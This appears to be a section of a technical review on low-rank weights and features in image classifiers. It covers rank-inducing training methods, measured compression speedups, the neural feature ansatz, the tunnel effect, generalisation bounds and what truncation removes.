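### Training that prepares a network for truncation

Training can also make the singular values fall faster before truncation. *Structure-Preserving Network Compression Via Low-Rank Induced Training Through Linear Layers Composition* (Alkhouri, Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes LoRITa, which stores each weight matrix as a product of several matrices during training. Unlike the thin factors of a factorised layer, these matrices are large enough to allow full rank. Ordinary weight decay on two such factors favours a small nuclear norm in their product, by the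 inequality from Khodak and colleagues. After training, LoRITa multiplies the factors together and truncates the result.

The extra factors take up memory during training. In the original design, a 768 × 3,072 matrix with 2.4 million weights becomes a pair of matrices with 11.8 million. González-Martínez and Liu used a smaller inner dimension that still allows full rank, which reduces the total to 2.9 million.

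Q3R, by Ghosh, Nguyen and Kümmerle, keeps ordinary weight matrices and adds a penalty used as a substitute for their rank. It must recompute singular value decompositions every few steps, and the user must set a target rank in advance.

SLORR, the method of González-Martínez and Liu, needs neither. One version penalises the nuclear norm. The other uses the squared Hoyer measure,

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

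which is 1 for a matrix of rank one and n for a matrix with n equal singular values. Shrinking the whole matrix doesn't change it, so training can lower the penalty only by making the singular values more unequal. A small step on this penalty alone enlarges every singular value above the sum of squares divided by the sum, and shrinks the rest. For singular values of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, that threshold is 85.5/16 = 5.3, so the 8 grows and the other five shrink.

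The gradients of both penalties require only the matrix UVᵀ, which is W with all its nonzero singular values set to one. SLORR approximates UVᵀ with six rounds of matrix multiplication, the same kind of calculation that Muon applies to gradients. Fewer rounds are not enough. In one test on ViT-B/16 truncated to 51% of its weights, accuracy was 0.2% with four rounds, 66.2% with six and 68.9% with ten.

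González-Martínez and Liu also prove a bound on the approximation error, but it guarantees almost nothing at these settings. With six rounds and their assumed smallest singular value of 0.001, the bound is (1 − 0.001²)^729 ≈ 0.999, barely below the error of 1 that would result from replacing UVᵀ with zero. The evidence that six rounds are enough comes from the experiments.

They compared the three methods by training existing ImageNet networks for 30 more passes through the data, then truncating every layer equally with no further training. Each figure is the best result among the settings they tried:

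| Accuracy after truncation | Weights kept | No rank penalty | LoRITa | Q3R | SLORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (76.1% at full size) | 54% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (84.9% at full size) | 51% | 17.8% | 48.3% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| ViT-L/16 (85.8% at full size) | 50% | 63.5% | 67.2% | not tested | 80.1% |

The penalties also lower the accuracy of the full network. The ViT-L/16 in the SLORR column scored 84.1% before truncation, 1.7 points below the ordinary model. On ViT-B/16, Q3R outperforms SLORR by more as compression increases. With 31% of the weights kept, Q3R's best result was 75.2%, against 66.4% for SLORR.

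LoRITa's gain on ViT-B/16 seems to come mostly from training two factors rather than from weight decay. Accuracy was 47.1% even with a decay strength of 0.0001, which shrinks the factors by only about 0.01% over the whole run. LoRITa did better when González-Martínez and Liu trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, the setting Alkhouri and colleagues designed it for. With 62% of the weights kept, its accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 61.1% for SLORR, 64.0% for Q3R and 4.4% for ordinary training.

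| Added cost of training | Time, ResNet-50 | Time, ViT-B/16 | Time, ViT-L/16 | GPU memory, ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRITa | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.0 GB |
| SLORR | 4.8% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 1.2 GB |
| Q3R, decomposition every 5 steps | 22% | 66% | 206% | 4.1 GB |
| Q3R, decomposition every 300 steps | 4.9% | 5.5% | 14% | 4.0 GB |

SLORR's overhead stays below 8% in all its variants. How much faster it is than Q3R depends on how often Q3R repeats its decompositions. In tests on ViT-B/16, repeating them every 300 steps instead of every 5 had little effect on accuracy at 51% of the weights. With the longer interval, the two methods take almost the same time on ViT-B/16, but SLORR is clearly faster on the larger ViT-L/16.

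### How strongly current networks resist truncation

González-Martínez and Liu write that modern models are "often not naturally amenable to aggressive factorization" without a significant loss of accuracy. The drop in ViT-B/16's accuracy to 12.1% supports this, but in their image classifiers they chose which singular values to remove only by size, and they compressed all layers equally or by a simple rule.

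DeiT-B differs from ViT-B/16 only in its training. Thoma and colleagues compressed it to about the same size with plain truncation and got 66.8% accuracy. FACTS and the rank search raised this to 81.3%, two points below the full network. So at half the weights, much of the apparent resistance to compression comes from the training recipe and the truncation method.

Factorising a 768 × 768 matrix halves its weights only if its rank is cut to 192, a quarter of full rank.

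Beyond that point, the claim holds up better. At 40% of the operations, FACTS with rank search reached 78.4% accuracy on DeiT-B but only 57.5% on Swin-B. Small networks are harder to compress than large ones. At 50% of the operations, the same method reached 67.6% on Swin-Small, 74.9% on Swin-B and 83.0% on Swin-Large. This fits the finding by Garg and colleagues that larger DeiT models use a smaller share of their available rank.

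Longer training may also make models harder to compress. González-Martínez and Liu trained small language models on four and eight times the usual amount of text, and the models became less compressible, with or without SLORR. They did not run this test on image classifiers.

### Measured speed, memory and energy

Thoma and colleagues halved the operations in the linear layers and measured speedups of 1.6 times for DeiT-B and 1.4 times for Swin-B on three generations of Nvidia GPU and an Intel CPU. Small additions can remove much of this gain. Azizi and colleagues' method gives each factorised layer a correction with 5% of the original layer's weights, which reduced the speedup on DeiT-B from about 1.6 to 1.3 times.

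Pruning removes weights instead of directions. In 2:4 sparsity, two of every four consecutive weights are zero, and recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits to skip them. But DeiT-B pruned this way ran at only 0.8 times its original speed on an A100 and 0.5 times on an H100, probably because its matrices are too small for the available software to use those circuits well.

Structured pruning removes whole units and leaves smaller ordinary matrices, so it is a stronger competitor:

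| DeiT-B | Weights (millions) | Time (ms) | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 87.3 | 58.8 | 83.3% | – |
| FACTS with rank search | 49.2 | 40.4 | 79.9% | 81.4% (1 pass) |
| Isomorphic pruning | 50.6 | 40.5 | 25.9% | 80.4% (5 passes) |
| DISP-LLM pruning | 50.1 | 42.7 | 40.1% | 79.8% (5 passes) |

Low rank and isomorphic pruning produce networks of almost the same size and speed, but the low-rank networks are far more accurate without fine-tuning and about one point more accurate after it. Five passes of fine-tuning is a short run, and the pruned networks might catch up with more. Thoma and colleagues write that one pass brings their network within 0.4 points of the original, which is consistent with using the DeiT-B with 81.8% accuracy as the baseline. The gap is 1.9 points when measured against the 83.3% in this table.

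Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. The full DeiT-B takes about 175 MB at 16 bits per weight, and the factorised version about 98 MB. Storing the full network at 8 bits would take 87 MB, so 8-bit quantisation alone saves more memory than this factorisation. Applying both would reduce the weights to about 49 MB. Thoma and colleagues did not test the combination or compare the accuracy of the two methods, but they name quantisation as a direction for future work.

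They report no energy measurements either. A speedup of 1.6 times would cut the energy per image by 38% if the processor drew the same power before and after compression. But factorising a layer changes how heavily the network uses the processor's arithmetic units and memory, and power depends on both.

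## What low rank says about the features a classifier learns

If a classifier keeps its accuracy after truncation, the directions that truncation removed were not necessary for that accuracy. The algebra does not show that the remaining rank equals the number of features the classifier has learned.

### Directions that a layer ignores

A layer whose weight matrix has rank k computes

Wh = σ₁u₁(v₁ᵀh) + … + σₖuₖ(vₖᵀh)

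so it depends on its input h only through the k numbers v₁ᵀh to vₖᵀh. Adding to h any vector perpendicular to all k of the v's leaves the output unchanged. Such vectors are called null directions. The 4,096 × 4,096 layer that Denton and colleagues truncated to rank 350 has 3,746 of them.

If W is only approximately low rank, the invariance is approximate too.

Even a full-rank weight matrix has null directions if it has more inputs than outputs. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so at least 20,992 independent input directions have no effect on its output, whatever its rank. In ResNets and transformers, a direction that one block's weights map to zero still reaches the next block through the skip connection.

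In the first layer, the null directions are changes to the picture itself. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, define a function f of d inputs as having rank r if it can be written as

f(x) = g(Ax)

where A is an r × d matrix and g is any function of r numbers. A fully connected network whose first weight matrix has rank k is therefore a function of rank at most k, however complicated its later layers are. The reverse doesn't hold. A full-rank first layer may pass on directions that later layers discard, so the rank of the first layer gives only an upper limit on how many directions the answer depends on.

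### Why k directions are not k features

Suppose a rank-2 layer's weight matrix W is stored as UV, where one row of V responds to fur and the other to wheels. If we replace the two rows with their sum and difference and adjust U to compensate, the new rows respond to "fur plus wheels" and "fur minus wheels", but W and the network's outputs stay the same. The same holds for any invertible 2 × 2 mixing of the rows. The weights of this layer therefore determine the plane that the two rows span, but don't single out any pair of directions within it.

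The singular value decomposition picks out particular directions by requiring them to be perpendicular, but features such as fur and wheels may not correspond to perpendicular directions. When several singular values are equal, the choice of perpendicular directions for them is also arbitrary. This happens in the label layer under full neural collapse, where K classes give K − 1 equal singular values.

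A layer of rank k can also detect more than k patterns. ReLU acts on each output separately, so each unit can respond to its own direction within the k-dimensional space. For example, a rank-2 layer with 100 units can detect 100 different combinations of the same two numbers. Súkeník and colleagues constructed a solution in which five directions were enough to separate ten classes.

### The neural feature ansatz

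A more answerable question is whether the directions that a layer amplifies are the ones that matter to the network's answer. The matrix WᵀW records the amplification, since a change d in the input changes the output by a vector of squared length dᵀWᵀWd. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that in trained networks

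WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for training image i, and f is the part of the network from that layer onwards. The gradient ∇f(hᵢ) points in the direction that increases the network's output fastest. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Its value along a direction measures how strongly, on average over the training images, small changes in that direction affect the output. The proposal is called the neural feature ansatz, where an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution. Later versions raise the right-hand side to some power.

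If the relation held exactly, the two sides would have the same rank. A low-rank weight matrix would then mean that, across all training images combined, the network's output depends on only a few directions of the layer's input.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz on photographs of faces, training fully connected networks to detect a necktie, a smile, rosy cheeks or a five o'clock shadow. In the first layer, the entries of the two matrices had a correlation of 0.970 to 0.998. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended the formula to convolution by taking gradients with respect to image patches. The correlation was above 0.9 in every convolution layer of AlexNet and VGG-13 trained on ImageNet, and higher than before training. When applied to photographs, both matrices from the early layers of these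 networks highlighted edges. The same calculation also produced edge detectors when they built it into a kernel machine, which uses no neural network.

Inspecting the entries of WᵀW can reveal what a network relies on, but knowing its rank cannot. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the corner of 1,000 photographs, gold for trucks and black for planes. The trained network relied on the star alone. Another network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the largest entries of its WᵀW corresponded to the eyes. Giving everyone the same lips lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

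A network may depend on few directions because it has found a shortcut. Morwani and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first layer uses a single feature. Yunis used how singular values behave during training to design a method that overcomes such spurious correlations, but only in simple settings.

However, high correlations are weak evidence about rank, because a few large entries or directions can dominate them. Suppose W has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, while the gradient matrix has rank one and points along W's strongest direction. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the gradient matrix is 0.995, although W has rank 101. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW in their tests on 121 tabular datasets, so those correlations are for the change made by training, which can have much lower rank than the trained weights.

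### When the ansatz holds

For deep linear networks, Tansley and colleagues prove an exact version. If the network has L layers, the starting weights are balanced and training follows gradient flow, then

W₁ᵀW₁ = (average gradient outer product)^(1/L)

at every moment of training. The gradient of a linear network is the same for every input, so the average is just W₁ᵀ⋯W_LᵀW_L⋯W₁. Balance allows W_LᵀW_L to be replaced by W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, and repeating this substitution down the layers turns the whole product into (W₁ᵀW₁)^L. For unbalanced starting weights, weight decay makes the difference between the two sides shrink exponentially.

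With ReLU the relation can fail even in a network that computes the target function perfectly. Their example is

f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0)

with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden units and no offsets must use the identity matrix as W, apart from rescaling its rows, so WᵀW is diagonal. The gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0), depending on the quadrant, and the average outer product has rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ½). No power of this matrix is diagonal.

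This example also shows a weakness in the usual test, the Pearson correlation used for the image networks above. When W is the identity, each entry of the gradient matrix is a quarter of the corresponding entry of WᵀW, plus a quarter. The correlation between the two matrices is therefore exactly 1, even though the ansatz is false for every exponent.

Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly without changing the function. So whether the ansatz holds depends on the weights that training produces, not only on the function the network computes.

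Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a relation that needs no guess. When training with weight decay has settled, λW = −G, where G is the average gradient. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

where ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on image i with respect to the layer's input. In fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of this formula generally matched better than those of the ansatz. That is partly by construction, since every network with zero gradient must satisfy the formula, and a good match mainly confirms that training had settled. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed training problems in which the ansatz's prediction was nearly uncorrelated with the true WᵀW.

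If the features hᵢ of every training image have no component along some direction d, then hᵢᵀd = 0 for every i. The formula then gives WᵀWd = 0, so the component of an input along d has no effect on the layer's output. Low-rank features therefore guarantee low-rank weights once training with weight decay has fully settled, though many practical networks never reach that point.

### Rank through the layers

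*Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) studies how many independent directions of change in the pixels still affect the features at each layer. This number is the rank of a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and a product never has higher rank than any of its factors, so the rank can only stay the same or fall with depth.

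A full Jacobian for part of ResNet-50 takes over 150 GB of memory and several days to compute for a single image. Feng and colleagues therefore used only the central 16 × 16 pixels, which limits the rank to 768. On ImageNet, the measured rank fell with depth in two ResNets, two transformers and two networks that mix patches without attention.

The theorem concerns exact rank, but the measured rank is the number of singular values above a fraction of the largest, which can rise as layers are combined. Suppose one layer multiplies two directions by 1 and 0.001, and the next multiplies them by 0.001 and 1. Together, the layers multiply both directions by 0.001. With a threshold of 1% of the largest singular value, the measured rank is one after the first layer and two after the second.

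The theorem also does not cover feature rank across images. A nonlinearity can bend a straight line into a curve that spans many dimensions, even though the curve itself is still one-dimensional. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* that almost every attention block in a vision transformer raised the feature rank.

For the features just before the label layer, Feng and colleagues asked how many principal components were enough to keep 95% of the network's accuracy on ImageNet:

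| Network | Feature dimensions | Components needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 149 | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 131 | 6% |
| GluMixer-24 | 384 | 199 | 52% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 384 | 196 | 51% |
| Swin-T | 768 | 344 | 45% |
| ViT-T | 192 | 109 | 57% |

They describe the final features of all these networks as low-dimensional, which fits ResNet-50 much better than ViT-T. The criterion is also fairly loose, since a network with 76% accuracy could lose 3.8 points and still meet it. But every network needed far fewer than the 999 directions that full neural collapse would give for 1,000 classes.

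When there are few classes, a classifier can be trained with a small feature space from the start. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ResNets with ten final features performed as well as versions with more.

### Classes that share directions

If 1,000 class scores depend on a few hundred directions, they can't all be independent. Feng and colleagues searched for classes whose score is nearly a weighted sum of a few other scores, using a regression that penalises the number and size of the weights. In ResNet-50, they found

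hamster ≈ 0.51 × broccoli + 0.42 × guinea pig + 0.26 × mousetrap + 0.21 × weasel + 0.18 × Angora rabbit

With this sum in place of the hamster score, the network still classified 98% of hamster images correctly. In GluMixer-24, the score for the junco, a small bird, was about −0.92 times the score for triumphal arch, and the network still classified 90% of junco images correctly after the same kind of replacement. Some scores can be computed from those of similar classes. In Swin-T, the score for the great egret was a sum of the scores for three other wading birds, the crane, little blue heron and spoonbill.

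Some dependence among class scores is unavoidable in ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 scores from 512 features. Apart from constant offsets, at least 488 of the scores are exact weighted sums of the others. More surprisingly, the scores of a few classes are sometimes enough to predict another class's score, even when some of those classes are unrelated to it. *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (2022) reports similar formulas that predict a class score in one network from a few scores in a separately trained network, so the dependencies aren't just accidents of a single training run.

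ResNet-50 computes its hamster and broccoli scores from the same features, and the regression finds a pattern in those scores, so these formulas don't mean that the network uses broccoli to recognise hamsters. Feng and colleagues argue that such entanglement between class scores would make a network perform poorly on new kinds of images, but they did not test this.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, tested features on new data. They trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the outputs of each layer of a trained network. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and then levelled off. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy, and the feature rank fell there to roughly the number of classes.

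| Network | Layers | First layer whose probe reaches 95% of final accuracy, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 |

Where the tunnel starts depends on the accuracy threshold. With a threshold of 98% of final accuracy, the tunnel of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 starts at layer 29 instead of layer 20. In fully connected networks, adding layers lengthened only the tunnel. Training on fewer classes also lengthened it.

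To measure transfer, Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained the probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, the last layer before the tunnel gave the highest accuracy on the new classes. Accuracy and feature rank then both declined over the layers of the tunnel.

Another experiment shows more directly that the tunnel discards information. A VGG-19 trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five forgot much of the first task. A new label layer recovered 74.4% accuracy on the first five classes when attached just before the tunnel, but only 56.1% when attached after it.

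The tunnel's weights changed little during training, but resetting them to their starting values caused a large loss of accuracy, so the trained network does depend on them. Networks trained with fewer layers did about as well as the full network, provided they had at least as many layers as the full network has before its tunnel.

All these networks were trained on small labelled images with 10 or 100 classes. The tunnels were shorter in ResNets than in plain networks. Masarczyk and colleagues measured the rank of the features, not the weights, so the tunnel layers need not have low-rank weight matrices. For example, the fixed late layers that Rangamani and colleagues tested had almost full rank.

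Grouping images by class accounts for only some of the directions that a network ignores. *Flat oceans* (2026) divides the rank deficit of each layer in a small MNIST network into the part that this grouping accounts for and the remainder. During training, the class part grew in the third hidden layer but stayed at zero in the second.

### Whether lower rank improves accuracy

Low feature rank doesn't always harm transfer. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that steers towards solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change a little. At each update, the method computes the ordinary gradient G and moves the weights by ρG/‖G‖, a small step that raises the loss. It then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights.

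In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the method lowered the feature rank, defined here as the number of principal components that hold 99% of the variance. It also improved test accuracy and made features from the third of the four groups of blocks more useful for classifying images from a different dataset. The link between low rank and poor transfer seen in the tunnel effect therefore does not always hold.

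But as ρ increased, the rank kept falling, while test accuracy rose and then fell. In vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the rank reduction was also modest by the last block, from 680 to 617 for ViT-B/16 and from 672 to 654 for ViT-B/32.

The drop in feature rank could be traced to its cause in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Every update includes a term that lowers the inputs to the active units, and some units end up inactive on every training image. At the largest ρ, only 10 of 100 units remained active on any image, and the feature rank fell from 19 to 4. The weights grew larger as ρ increased, the opposite of what weight decay does. In the deeper networks, inactive units accounted for only part of the drop in rank. In a vision transformer they accounted for none of it, and the drop came mainly from the attention blocks.

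They then tried to get the benefit from low rank alone. They trained a pair of networks to match photographs with captions and factorised the last layer of each to limit its rank:

| Change in retrieval error (percentage points) | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank last layers | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Sharpness-aware training | −4.7 | −3.0 |

The two columns list errors in matching by image and by text. Forcing the rank down did not reproduce the improvement, and Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that low rank is a side effect of the method. The comparison is imperfect because it restricts the rank of only the last layers and concerns retrieval, not classification.

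Other comparisons also give inconsistent results on whether lower rank is better. Galanti and colleagues found a marginal benefit from lower-rank weights, while Garrod and colleagues found worse accuracy when the class scores had lower rank. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks with a higher effective dimension in their final features tended to be more accurate, after controlling for model size.

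Networks that memorise false labels provide another test, since they can't generalise from those labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts the principal components that hold 99% of the variance within each class. As the share of wrong training labels increased, the count rose in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but fell in AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. A low count therefore doesn't reliably distinguish learning from memorising.

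### What the mathematical bounds guarantee

There is a general reason to expect a compressible network to generalise. If a compressed network fits into B bits, there are at most 2^B such networks. For any one of them, the probability that its error rate on N random training images is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2Nε²). Adding up these probabilities for all 2^B networks shows that, with high probability, the gap for every one of them is at most about

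√(B ln 2 / 2N)

The coding scheme must be fixed before seeing the training images, and the guarantee applies to the compressed network, not the original.

Current low-rank compression doesn't shrink networks nearly enough to make this bound informative. The version of DeiT-B that Thoma and colleagues reduced to 49.2 million weights would need 394 million bits at 8 bits per weight. With ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the bound on the gap is about 10, but an error rate can't exceed 1. To guarantee a gap below 50 percentage points, the network could have only about 117,000 8-bit weights. Ledent and colleagues note that other researchers have obtained informative bounds for practical networks by compression and similar processing, so the approach may still work.

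Their own bounds use the rank of the weight matrices without compressing the network. For a fully connected network of width w and depth L with matrices of rank r, the number of training images needed grows like

w · r · L²

up to constants and logarithms. With ten layers of width 1,000, this is 5 million for rank 50. Counting all the weights instead gives 100 million, and an older bound based on Frobenius norms can grow like r^L, which is about 10¹⁷ here. Low rank helps a great deal, but 5 million is still far more than the 60,000 images of MNIST.

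Trained matrices are only approximately low rank, so the bounds replace the rank with

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …) / σ₁^p

for an adjustable p. As p approaches zero, this becomes the exact rank, and at p = 2 it is the stable rank. Choosing a larger p discounts small singular values, but it brings in another factor, the product of all the layers' largest singular values raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). Take the earlier matrix with singular values 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and suppose that it is one of ten layers whose largest singular values multiply to 1,024:

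| p | Rank term | Rank term as it enters the bound | Factor from the product of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 102 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.2 | 1,024 |

Here the exact rank gives the best bound, so small singular values count as much as large ones. If the product were smaller, a larger p could give a better bound.

Even a tight bound would show only that low rank is enough for good generalisation, not that it explains why trained networks generalise well. Low rank also does not seem necessary, since sparse versions of VGG-19, whose matrices can have high rank, were more accurate than low-rank versions of the same size.

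### What truncation removes

Compression studies usually report accuracy averaged over clean test images, which can hide large losses on a few classes. ImageNet's test images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, so misclassifying every image in one class lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When Thoma and colleagues compressed DeiT-B, its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.3%. That drop could reflect a slight decline across all classes or complete failure on about 24 of them.

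Data-aware truncation could remove a direction that only one class depends on. Suppose one class in 1,000 uses a certain direction, with a size of 10, while all images use another direction with a size of 1. The average squared sizes are 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 and 1. If the layer amplifies both directions equally, truncation drops the first direction before the second, even if the network needs it to recognise that class. Weighting by the training loss doesn't fully solve this, because it also averages over images. The risk is greater for classes that are rare in the sample images.

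Corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy photographs, may activate directions that clean images rarely activate. Ignoring these directions helps if they carry only noise and hurts if they carry information the network needs to compensate for the corruption, and the algebra doesn't determine in general which is the case.

Truncation offers little protection against adversarial inputs, which an attacker changes slightly to cause a mistake. The attacker can choose a direction that the truncated layer still responds to, and truncation doesn't change the largest singular value, which sets the layer's strongest possible response. The benefit may be small even against random noise. If the noise is spread equally over all directions, truncating the six-value matrix to rank 2 leaves 94% of its average squared response.

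Experiments on a related property suggest that truncation could affect some kinds of robustness differently from others. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted image classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to be more or less sensitive to fine detail. They treat a preference for coarse patterns as a bias towards simple functions. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from new sources and against attacks designed on other models, but worse against direct attacks. These results may not carry over to truncated networks, because Chang and colleagues did not measure rank and a low-rank layer can respond to fine detail as easily as to coarse patterns.
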